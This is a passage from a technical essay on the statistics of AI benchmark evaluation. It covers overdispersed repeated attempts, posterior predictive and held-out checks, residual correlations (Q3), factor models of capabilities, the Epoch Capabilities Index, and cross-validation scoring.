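in which *B* is a standard function that most statistical software can calculate. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits this formula to ten samples per question in order to predict how often a system will succeed repeatedly.

Two attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ = 1/(κ+1), and the variance of the number of passes grows by the factor

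$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

Average success is 50% in every row of this table, yet the forecasts are very different:

| Concentration κ | Correlation ρ | Expected all-or-nothing tasks in ten | Chance of at least one pass in ten attempts at a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (binomial) | 0 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 7.7 | 62% |

With κ at 0.2, all ten tasks are all-or-nothing in about 7% of simulated data sets, so the ten-task data no longer look impossible. The last column matters when even one success is a concern. Under the binomial model, a system is nearly certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but under strong clumping it fails all ten attempts on more than a third of tasks, even if its overall performance looks average.

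The correlation also weakens the evidence of misfit in the earlier example. The Pearson statistic of 10.3 had a probability of about 0.006 if all 40 attempts at each length were independent. If they were instead eight attempts at each of five tasks, with a within-task correlation of 0.3, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The statistic would then fall to 3.3, the probability would rise to about 0.19, and the largest residual would shrink from −2.1 to −1.2. The plateau on short tasks may still be real, but 20 tasks are too few to establish it.

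Correlation also limits how much extra attempts improve precision. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that running a benchmark three times instead of once reduced the standard error by only about 5%. Under the variance formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Rankings improved much more, as a second run removed about 83% of the cases in which a single run put two systems in the wrong order. This is probably because the systems all answer the same questions, so the choice of questions affects their scores in a similar way and partly cancels when they are compared. Random variation between attempts doesn't cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise and measures them separately. It also reports that a Beta model fits the observed results well.

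A single attempt per task can't reveal this kind of overdispersion, because a pass looks the same whether the task's true success rate is 55% or 100%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports repeated runs on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. In a single run, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a true pass rate above 90% was 6. On a different set of 15 tasks, the agent failed four in a single run but solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 attempts. The all-or-nothing pattern is therefore a matter of degree, and it can differ between sets of questions within one benchmark.

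### Evidence from agent benchmarks

Luettgau and colleagues found that success rates on GAIA tasks clumped strongly at 0 and 1, with few in between. They tested four systems (o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview) on 165 tasks, usually with ten attempts per task and setting, and collected 11,650 results. They say such clumping is common in agent evaluations.

They then compared a binomial with a beta-binomial model. Both sum terms for the system, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning the system may do and the individual task to get a probability of success. The binomial model treats this probability as exact, while the beta-binomial model treats it as an average around which the success rate for each combination of system, task and setting varies. The beta-binomial model did better on WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new results from its fit to the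 existing ones, with a penalty for flexibility.

Luettgau and colleagues attribute the advantage to task-level variation that the binomial model leaves out, but that model's formula also has a term for each task. The advantage must therefore come mostly from finer variation, such as particular systems doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks, unless the narrow prior on the task term kept the binomial model from fully capturing the differences between tasks. With 11,650 results, the prior seems the less likely explanation.

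They also read the WAIC comparison as evidence that extra reasoning improves performance, because the beta-binomial model beat a simpler model without a reasoning term. But the simpler model was also binomial rather than beta-binomial, and that difference alone could explain its worse score. The estimates are better evidence, because the 95% interval for the effect of reasoning lay above zero for o3-mini at every difficulty level and for o1 on all but the hard tasks.

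WAIC only ranks the candidates, so the best of the three models may still fit poorly. An analyst could check whether the beta-binomial model reproduces the pile-up at 0 and 1 by simulating data from it and counting the all-or-nothing tasks. This is a posterior predictive check, which Luettgau and colleagues mark as "not covered here". It would be worth running because their model has a single κ for every system and task, which may be too simple if some kinds of task are much more all-or-nothing than others.

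In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek add the same single κ to a Rasch model and fit it to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted both benchmarks much better. The order of the systems barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. Allowing for correlated attempts gives each attempt less weight without favouring any system, so the estimates keep their order while their intervals widen. A published ranking can therefore stay much the same after this correction even when many neighbouring systems can no longer be reliably told apart.

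Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, report a similar result for cybersecurity. It isn't independent support, since Buran and Čadek are among the co-authors. Ten fairly small AI systems searched for 95 known vulnerabilities in real software, with four passes in each of two settings. The results were much less clumped than on GAIA. Where a system found a vulnerability at least once, it missed it on at least one of the other passes 62% of the time. Even so, the beta-binomial Rasch model beat the ordinary one by 155 points on a score for predicting held-out results, with a standard error of 21. (Simecek and colleagues describe a small κ as meaning that passes agree less than coin tosses would. In their formula, it means that they agree more.)

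They also tried giving each vulnerability its own slope, as in the two-parameter model. The slopes improved the score by about 45 points without κ, but made no detectable difference once κ was in the model. An added feature can improve the fit by making up for a different feature that the model lacks. An analyst who had never tried κ might have concluded that some vulnerabilities separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others, when the slopes were mostly making up for correlated passes.

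A single Beta distribution also has a limited range of shapes. It can have one hump or pile up at both ends, but it can't combine a pile at 0 with a hump at 70%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) mixes several Beta distributions to allow more complex shapes. But its model doesn't account for question difficulty shared across systems, so it complements the Rasch approach but can't replace it.

### Using the data twice

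The main objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting pulls the simulations towards the real data, so the real data look more ordinary than they should. When the model is right, an ideal p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases. Posterior predictive p-values generally cluster around one half instead, as Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*. A threshold of 0.05 then flags a correct model in fewer than 5% of cases, and it also misses many wrong ones. The problem has been known since at least 2000, when Bayarri and Berger, and separately Robins and colleagues, published analyses of p-values for models with unknown quantities.

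The check on the mean in the ten-task example is an extreme case, because its p-value is about 0.5 whatever the data. The count of all-or-nothing tasks is affected much less, since no value of the single probability could make the model match it. A posterior predictive p-value near 0 or 1 is good evidence of misfit, because the model failed to match the data even after being fitted to them. A p-value of 0.4, however, is weak evidence of a good fit, especially if fitting the model nearly guarantees that the test quantity will match.

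One remedy is to calibrate the p-value by simulating many data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each one, and running the same check on each. This shows what p-values to expect when the model is right. If correct models almost always give values between 0.3 and 0.7, then 0.1 suggests a problem with the model. Tesso and Vehtari cite an argument by Moran and colleagues (2024) that calibration does not necessarily make a check better at finding flaws. For example, if a check on the mean gives a p-value of about 0.5 for every data set, calibration spreads these nearly identical values over the whole range from 0 to 1, but the differences between them still do not indicate whether the tasks vary. Calibration also takes a lot of computation because it requires many refits.

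Another remedy is to hold back some data, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-back data. When attempts are repeated, the result depends heavily on what the analyst holds back. Suppose she fits the single-probability model to five of the ten tasks, chosen at random, and predicts the total number of passes on the other five. The five always-passed tasks can't divide evenly between the two halves, so the halves always have different totals. In about four splits out of five, one half has three of these tasks and the other has two, and the prediction is off by about two standard deviations. In the remaining splits it is off by seven or more. Even the mean can therefore expose the model when whole tasks are held back. If she instead holds back five attempts at every task, each half has 25 passes out of 50, and the mean again shows no misfit.

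According to Tesso and Vehtari, Moran and colleagues found in experiments that a single split of the data detected more flaws than the calibrated checks did, even though holding back data leaves less for the fit, which could make flaws harder to find.

Leave-one-out checks give up much less data. For each observation in turn, the analyst fits the model to all the others and records where the left-out observation falls in the predicted distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If the model is right, these positions should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. In the ten-task example, whichever task is left out, the model fitted to the other nine gives that task's actual result a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Tesso and Vehtari prove that the positions are not independent, because each observation helps to fit the model that predicts all the others. Ordinary tests for an even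 spread therefore reject too rarely, and Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that allow for the dependence.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped develop posterior predictive checks, argues that they should show which features of the data a model fails to reproduce, often in a graph, so that the analyst can decide whether those failures matter and how to improve the model. He rejects the premise that the checks should work like significance tests, which aim to reject a true model at a fixed rate, because he thinks every model is wrong somewhere. On this view, a p-value of 0.5 for the mean correctly indicates that the model reproduces the mean.

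This answers the objection well for an analyst who is building a model and trying out many test quantities. It is less reassuring when a developer reports that its statistical model "passed a posterior predictive check" to support a claim about an AI system. Readers need to know which quantity the developer checked and whether the model could have failed the check. A test on held-back tasks is usually more convincing in that setting.

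### Checking frozen models against new results

Li and Ding (2026) used new data for their check in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. They studied AI systems that grade the work of others. Many benchmarks rely on such systems, so grading errors can carry over into capability estimates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in shuffled order, and accepted or rejected each proposal in turn.

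The ratings depended on the order of the proposals. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding modelled the log-odds of acceptance as the sum of the proposal's quality, the effect of up to three previous ratings, an effect for the first proposal in a batch, and a term for how strict the judge was in that batch.

They then froze the fitted models and collected 100 new batches. From each model they simulated 500 data sets, keeping the proposals in the same order as in the new batches. Their main test quantities described how often one rating came one, two or three places after another. There were 36 of these quantities across the three judges, and 34 of the real values (94.4%) fell inside the simulated 95% intervals. Both misses were in how often GPT-5.4-mini accepted a proposal two or three places after a rejection.

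The double-use objection doesn't apply because the new batches weren't used in the fit. Li and Ding simulated from the single best estimate of each model, not from a range of posterior draws, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the estimates. They therefore call the result a diagnostic, not a formal test. Leaving out that uncertainty makes the intervals narrower, so the observed results should be less likely to fall inside them.

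This check is limited, though, because its test quantities concern the same dependence on earlier ratings that the models were built to describe. The models also assume that the effect of an earlier rating doesn't depend on which proposal comes next. A judge might be unusually harsh on a mediocre proposal just after an excellent one on the same subject, and averages over all the proposals could hide this. Since the new batches reshuffled the same pool of proposals, passing the check is evidence about new orderings, not about new proposals or new kinds of work.

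### Letting a language model choose the test quantities

Every check so far relies on someone thinking of the right test quantity. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this step with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave it a description of a data set and the code of a statistical model, and asked for test quantities that might expose a flaw. It wrote each one as a short program. Their software then ran the programs on the real data and on simulated data, calculated a p-value for each quantity, and tightened the significance threshold to account for the number of quantities tried.

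The division of labour is sensible because a language model can easily invent a plausible criticism but can't control whether the simulations support it. In one trial, Li and colleagues fitted a model of household radon levels that left out the floor on which each measurement was taken. The software kept five of twenty proposed criticisms, and four of those five identified the missing variable. When a language model criticised the predictions without a statistical test, the resulting revisions often added irrelevant variables as well.

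They also planted flaws in simulated data sets, including overdispersed counts fitted with a model that didn't allow for overdispersion. The proposed quantities detected more flaws than standard checks of the mean and variance, at the same false alarm rate. When a second language model used the criticisms to revise published statistical models, the revised version predicted clearly better (by more than two standard errors) for 82% of the data sets. Some of this gain came from the language model's general knowledge of statistics. Revisions based on the criticisms predicted clearly better than revisions based on the statistical model's code alone for 53% of the data sets, and clearly worse for 29%.

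The p-values were posterior predictive, so a clean result is only weak evidence of a good fit. They were also one-sided. If the real data had much less of a feature than the simulations, the p-value would be near 1 and the software would not flag the mismatch, unless the language model had defined the quantity the other way round. GPT-4 Turbo was not given the data or the predictions, and it sometimes missed obvious problems, such as a statistical model that predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. For a table of AI test results, a critic working this way would depend heavily on the description. If the description omits that many rows are repeated attempts at the same task, the critic has little reason to propose counting the tasks that always pass or always fail.

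## Correlated residuals and the number of capabilities

Attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and outcomes on different tasks can be correlated too. For example, two coding problems may need the same obscure library, and a system that can't use it will fail both, however capable it is otherwise. Item response models rule this out by assuming that results are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. Testing specialists call this assumption local independence.

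Residuals provide a direct check of the model. Raw results on two items usually correlate across systems because strong systems pass both more often. Taking residuals removes this effect of ability. If the model is right, only luck remains, and luck on one item is unrelated to luck on another, so the residuals should be nearly uncorrelated.

The residuals won't be exactly uncorrelated, because the analyst estimates ability from the same results. A lucky pass raises a system's estimated ability, which raises its expected results on the other items and lowers their residuals. With *k* items, this produces an average correlation of about −1/(*k*−1), which is −0.11 for ten items and −0.001 for a thousand.

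### Yen's Q3 and the effective number of items

The usual statistic is Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It is the correlation, across systems, between the residuals of two items. Suppose six systems each try two items once:

| System | Residual on item 1 | Residual on item 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
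| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

Both columns of residuals add up to zero, so there are no means to subtract. The products add up to 0.54, and the squared residuals to 0.58 for item 1 and 0.56 for item 2:

$$Q_3 = \frac{0.54}{\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.56}} \approx 0.95$$

A positive residual means the system passed the item and a negative one means it failed, so three systems passed both items, three failed both, and none passed only one.

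Correlated items carry less information than their number suggests. If every pair among *n* items has a residual correlation of ρ, the items are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the variance factor for repeated attempts, now applied to items. Ten items with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. An error bar that assumes independence would be too narrow by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. Adding more items of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

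In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) argues that reliability is generally not a concern for AI benchmarks, because measurement error becomes negligible when a test is long enough. This is true only if the items are independent enough. He also notes that benchmark builders can clone an item many times, which is an easy way to create dependent items. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 questions might consist of 100 templates with ten versions each. If the residual correlation within each template is 0.5, the benchmark provides about as much information as 182 independent questions.

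Dependence can distort the ability scale as well as the error bars. Items that share a quirk predict each other well, so a two-parameter model may give them steep slopes, as if they measured ability well. The ability score then depends heavily on the quirk.

### Cut-offs when systems are few

Analysts often flag pairs with a Q3 above 0.20, but whether that threshold makes sense depends on the number of systems. If residuals are roughly bell-shaped, about 35% of unrelated pairs exceed 0.20 by chance when there are six systems. About 9% do with 48 systems, and almost none do with several thousand. Even the 0.95 in the example isn't conclusive, because about one unrelated pair in 500 would reach it by chance with six systems. A benchmark of 1,000 items has almost 500,000 pairs, so if all were unrelated, roughly 1,000 would reach 0.95.

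The simulate-and-refit procedure that calibrates predictive p-values, called a parametric bootstrap, also gives a better cut-off for Q3. Local independence holds in the simulated tables by construction, so their Q3 values reflect only chance and estimation error.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used this method on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge marks as met or not met. The items were the criteria, and the "test takers" were 48 responses by one system to the same prompt. For each pair of criteria, they estimated the quality of every response from the remaining criteria only, so that the pair couldn't affect the estimates used to test it. Errors in these rough estimates push the correlations upwards.

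In simulated tables with no dependence, ten per prompt, the mean Q3 was 0.061. In the real data it was 0.045, averaged over four data sets, so that value is not by itself evidence of even mild dependence.

The individual pairs were less reassuring. A threshold that flagged 5% of simulated pairs flagged 14% of real ones, with 5.9% agreeing too much and 8.1% too little. Among pairs of criteria with similar wording, 18.5% agreed too much, but so did 11.2% of the simulated versions of those pairs. Only the difference between these rates is evidence that similar wording causes dependence, so a fixed cut-off would have exaggerated the effect.

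### Two benchmark studies that point different ways

Li, Tang and colleagues found little dependence in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026). They were building an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the results so far. It needed 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. They calibrated the test on 3,467 to 4,680 systems per benchmark from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available systems.

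Li and colleagues found a mean Q3 between 0.002 and 0.011 on all five of their benchmarks. After they adjusted for the average level, Q3 exceeded 0.20 for 1.0% of item pairs in HellaSwag, 2.1% in TruthfulQA and 0.2% in GSM8K. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and think the exceptions probably come from shared templates or topics.

The mean close to zero is weak evidence for this, because fitting an ability score to each system nearly guarantees it. The share of large correlations is more informative, and even 1% can matter. If 1% of pairs had a true residual correlation of 0.2 and the rest had none, HellaSwag's 5,600 questions would carry only as much information as about 460 independent ones. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because negative correlations elsewhere would offset some of the loss. For 41 questions drawn at random, the loss would be under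 10%. But an adaptive test favors questions with steep slopes rather than drawing at random, and dependent questions can have slopes that are too steep.

METR's data look worse. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Cozmin Ududec calculated the residuals from METR's curve and correlated them between pairs of systems across tasks and, as Q3 does, between pairs of tasks across systems. Both sets of correlations showed clear groups of systems or tasks whose residuals rose and fell together.

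A plausible explanation for the blocks among systems is that METR's curve predicts success from a task's length alone. If a task is harder than its length suggests, most systems do worse on it than predicted, so their residuals fall together. The effect is strongest among systems of similar ability, because a system's residuals are small on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for it.

Ududec's alternative treats a long task as a chain of steps that must all go well enough. If π<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of completing step *i* after completing the earlier ones, then

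$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i \pi_i = e^{-H}, \qquad H = \sum_i -\ln \pi_i$$

Twenty steps at 98% each, for example, give a 67% chance of success. Ududec modelled the logarithm of *H* with a term for the system, a power of the task's length, terms for the task, and noise. With this model, the blocks among systems disappeared but those among tasks stayed. He isn't sure why, and suspects that something in the model is still wrong.

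The new model changes the shape of the curve and also adds terms for the tasks, so the improvement doesn't show that the chain of steps is the right description. Adding task terms to METR's curve might have removed the same blocks. But a task term makes a task harder or easier for every system, so it can't describe a group of tasks that suits some systems better than others. Systems with several distinct abilities would be expected to produce that pattern, but families of near-duplicate tasks could also produce it. The talk gives no figures for the correlations and no simulated comparison. METR has also tested far fewer systems than it has tasks, which makes each correlation between two tasks noisy.

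The two results are compatible. The adaptive test's statistical model estimates a separate difficulty for every question, and Li and colleagues had already removed questions that barely correlated with the total score. METR's curve has no estimated difficulties, and its suite contains families of related tasks.

### Systems that share a base

Q3 also assumes that the systems are separate test takers. Suppose that systems 1, 2 and 5 in the worked example are fine-tuned versions of one base system (the same system after different further training), and that 3, 4 and 6 are versions of another. There are in effect only two test takers, one that passed both items and one that failed both. A correlation computed from two points is always +1 or −1, so the value of 0.95 would mean almost nothing.

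This problem is serious on public leaderboards. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base systems. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn that these shared origins make results look more precise than they are and bias them towards the largest families. If 4,000 entries came in families of 40, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 195 independent systems. Li and colleagues took their systems from the same leaderboard, so their sample also contains less independent information than its size suggests.

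The contributor, meaning the source of an entry, accounted for 8.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 4.2% for a system's architecture and 1.9% for its type of tuning or deployment. Hardy and colleagues therefore include an effect for each contributor when they estimate how ability depends on size. A simpler check is to keep one system per family and see whether the same pairs of items still have strongly correlated residuals. With closed systems, an outsider often can't tell whether two releases share a base model, and may have to group them by developer.

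### How many abilities?

A few correlated pairs suggest duplicate questions. If whole groups of items have correlated residuals, one ability may not be enough to explain the results. Analysts examine this with factor models, which describe the result of system *i* on test *j* as

$$y_{ij} = \nu_j + \sum_f \lambda_{jf}\,\eta_{if} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here η is the system's level on factor *f*, ν is the test's average level, and ε is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. The loading λ shows how strongly the test depends on the factor. With a single factor and standardised scores, the model predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

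A single factor can have high loadings on every test and still fit the correlations poorly. For example, three maths tests and three coding tests might correlate at 0.8 within a subject and 0.6 between subjects. The best single factor has a loading of about 0.82 on all six tests, but it predicts a correlation of 0.68 for every pair, which is too low within subjects and too high between them. Two factors, one for each subject, with loadings of about 0.89 and a correlation of 0.75 between them, reproduce all the correlations exactly.

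Several indices summarise this kind of misfit:

- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. Values up to 0.08 conventionally count as good. In the six-test example it is 0.098 if only the 15 pairs count.
- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom. With a chi-square misfit statistic χ², *d* degrees of freedom and *N* systems, it is √(max(χ² − *d*, 0)/(*d*(*N* − 1))). Values up to 0.06 conventionally count as close fit.
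- CFI, the comparative fit index, measures the improvement over a model in which no items correlate at all. A good fit is 0.95 or more.

None of these shows where the misfit is, so analysts use modification indices to find it. A modification index estimates how much χ² would fall if the model allowed one more connection, such as a correlation between two items' residuals. For a single planned test, a fall of more than 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The expected parameter change estimates the size and sign of that correlation.

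As Hardy and colleagues explain, a large modification index shows that a restriction is wrong, but not why. Two items may be near-duplicates, or some systems may regularly answer in a format that the scorer rejects. The second problem links every item that needs that format, even if the questions have nothing else in common.

Analysts using modification indices may also be tempted to keep adding connections until the fit looks good. This improves the fit even when the added connections describe only chance patterns, and it can lead to impossible results. Suppose test A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, while B and C correlate at 0.7. For one factor to explain this, A's squared loading would have to be 0.9 × 0.9/0.7, or about 1.16. The factor would then explain 116% of A's variance, leaving an unexplained variance of −0.16. Variance can't be negative, so such a result means the model has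 the wrong structure or the data can't support it.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues compared six factor models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have thousands of items, they drew a small random sample of items from each one, fitted all six models, and repeated this 400 times. The table shows the median results.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
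|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Bifactor: a general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

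The model in the first row is clearly wrong, since systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Among the rest, even the model with a single general ability is acceptable by RMSEA, but the most flexible model still fails by CFI and SRMR. RMSEA is more lenient here because it divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, and models with many items have many degrees of freedom. The conventional cut-offs also come from studies with 200 to 500 test takers and fewer than 30 items, so Hardy and colleagues don't rely on them alone. They prefer the ordinary bifactor model, partly because the most flexible model predicted held-out results much worse.

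They also shuffled the items among the benchmarks at random and refitted the models. The flexible models still fitted well, so part of their advantage comes from flexibility rather than real differences between the benchmarks. All six models underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are related.

The residuals between IFEval and MuSR stood out in the other direction, meaning that the statistical models predicted a stronger link than the data contained. IFEval tests whether systems follow precise instructions, and MuSR tests informal multi-step reasoning. Systems tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the ability specific to IFEval and somewhat lower on the one specific to MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that such tuning may harm informal reasoning. But the estimate for MuSR varied a lot, and the tuned systems may also differ from the others in many ways.

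### Size as a hidden factor

The general ability in these analyses may mostly reflect a system's size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor models often recover little more than a proxy for the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Factor analysis was developed to study people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the standard models don't include one.

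For example, suppose two tests correlate at 0.75, and each correlates at 0.7 with the logarithm of size. Size alone would make the tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Among systems of equal size, the correlation would be (0.75 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.51. Size would then explain much of the apparent general ability, but systems of the same size would still differ in a way that affects both tests.

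If larger systems really are more capable, subtracting the effect of size removes part of the capability the analyst wants to measure. Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size helps determine a system's capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this model did better than ordinary factor models on fit indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models that use size-based scaling laws without allowing for measurement error.

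Hardy and colleagues keep the general ability and find that it rises steeply and consistently with model size, measured by the number of parameters. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, also rises with size, but less consistently. The abilities specific to the other benchmarks have little reliable relationship with size. In both studies, size drives much of what benchmarks have in common, but only Hardy and colleagues keep that common part as a single general ability. Neither approach is easy to apply to the leading commercial systems, because most of their developers don't publish parameter counts.

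### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each system a single number. Rearranging Ho and colleagues' formula shows what that implies:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$$

where *s* is the score. On any two benchmarks, the log-odds of the systems' scores should therefore lie on a straight line, apart from noise. Systems may differ in how far along the line they are, but none should be unusually good at one benchmark for its level on the other.

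Residuals by benchmark show how far this is from the truth. If two coding benchmarks and two maths benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, a system that scores 80% on both coding benchmarks and 60% on both maths benchmarks gets the same index value as a system that does the reverse. The model predicts 70% on every benchmark for both systems, so the first system's residuals are +10 points on coding and −10 on maths, and the second's are the opposite. If many systems show such patterns, the residuals form a coding block and a maths block, and the index is averaging two abilities. Someone choosing a system to write software needs to know about the residuals, because the index rates these two systems equally.

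Such blocks are hard to find in the real data because most of Ho and colleagues' table is empty. If the scores were spread at random, a typical pair of benchmarks would have only about seven systems in common. With seven systems, about one unrelated pair in eight has a residual correlation above 0.5 by chance. A bootstrap that leaves the same cells empty would show which blocks are larger than chance would produce.

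Precision also falls as benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best systems score close to 100%. The curve is then so flat that a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score. For a benchmark with a slope of 1:

| Score | Change in *C* for each point of score | Standard error of *C* from 100 independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
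| 98% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Faulty answer keys make this worse. If 2% of the keys are wrong and no system reproduces the errors, a perfect system scores 98%. The formula then places it 3.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and any more capable system gets the same value. A saturated benchmark also produces small residuals for all strong systems, so small residuals there are little evidence that the model fits.

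Saturation can change what the index measures. Suppose a system scores 98% on eight benchmarks and 50% on two others, all with the same slope. In a least-squares fit like Ho and colleagues', the two unsaturated benchmarks have about 98% of the weight in determining *C*. If both test mathematics, the index is close to a maths score for the strongest systems, while it remains a broad average for weaker ones. New, harder benchmarks restore precision, but estimates of their difficulty and slope initially depend on results from only a few systems.

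The best argument for a single number is that it can track overall progress even when it fits poorly. In the example with three maths and three coding tests, one factor failed the SRMR cut-off, but the average of all six tests still correlates at 0.92 with the average of either subject. Systems released over several years differ so much in general ability that their different strengths and weaknesses barely affect the broad trend.

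Hardy and colleagues' results partly support this. Their ranking of systems by general ability, adjusted for contributor and type of tuning, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking, and about 90% of the systems in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 systems in the leaderboard's top 1% did so. Some of this reshuffling comes from the adjustments. Another likely reason is that the best systems have similar general ability, so their particular strengths matter more. In the six-test example, halving the spread in general ability and changing nothing else would lower the correlation between a maths test and a coding test from 0.6 to 0.27.

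## Comparing statistical models on held-out results

A very flexible statistical model, like the last of Hardy and colleagues' six factor models, can fit the data best partly by matching chance features that won't recur in new results. Held-out prediction exposes this in four steps:

1. Split the table of results into one part for fitting and another for testing.
2. Fit each candidate model to the first part only. Preparatory steps such as rescaling scores must also use only this part, or information about the test results leaks into the fit.
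3. Use each fitted model to give a probability to every result in the second part.
4. Score the probabilities against what happened.

In *K*-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into *K* parts (often ten) and repeats these steps, using each part once as the test set. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single observation.

### Scoring the predictions

Counting correct predictions wastes information, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. The two usual scores for a pass/fail result use the whole probability. With *y* = 1 for a pass, *y* = 0 for a failure and *p* for the predicted chance of a pass,

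$$\text{log score} = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for the Brier score. If an attempt fails after a forecast of a 90% chance of success, the log score is −2.3 and the Brier score is 0.81. After a 99% forecast, they are −4.6 and 0.98. The log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, and a single failure after a 100% forecast makes it minus infinity. With either score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

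Bayesian analysts usually add up log scores. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define the target as the expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD), the total log score that a model would be expected to earn on a new data set of the same size. The total for the data used in the fit overestimates it. The leave-one-out estimate, ELPD-LOO, is

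$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where *y*<sub>−*i*</sub> is all the data except observation *i*.

Refitting a Bayesian model thousands of times is slow, so software approximates this sum from a single fit. Vehtari and colleagues recommend PSIS-LOO, which imitates a fit without observation *i* by giving more weight to posterior draws under which *i* was improbable. A diagnostic called k-hat shows when this approximation is unreliable. If k-hat exceeds 0.7 for a few observations, they advise refitting without each of those, or using *K*-fold cross-validation if there are many. WAIC approximates the same target by subtracting a penalty from the in-sample total. The penalty is the posterior variance of each observation's log probability, summed over observations. WAIC agrees with leave-one-out in large samples, but it can be too optimistic when priors are weak or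 a few observations are very influential.

### Choosing what to leave out

A held-out score supports a claim only if the held-out data stand in the same relation to the fitted data as the cases in the claim. Take the earlier ten-task example, in which a system always passed five tasks and always failed the other five. One statistical model gives all the tasks a single success rate, and another gives each task its own rate. Both start from flat priors. The table shows the probability that each model gives to what actually happened:

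| Model | One attempt left out | Whole task left out: its first attempt | Whole task left out: all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all tasks | 50% | 45% | 0.05% |
| A separate rate for each task | 91% | 50% | 9% |

Leaving out single attempts makes the second model look excellent, because the fit still includes nine attempts at the same task, all with the same outcome. For a task it has no results on, its forecast is no better than a coin toss. Its advantage on new tasks, shown in the last column, is that it allows for attempts at one task having the same outcome. An analyst who scores new tasks one attempt at a time would miss most of this advantage.

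The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to leave out |
|---|---|
| The system will pass a task in the suite if it tries again | Single attempts |
| It will pass a new task much like the others | All attempts at a task |
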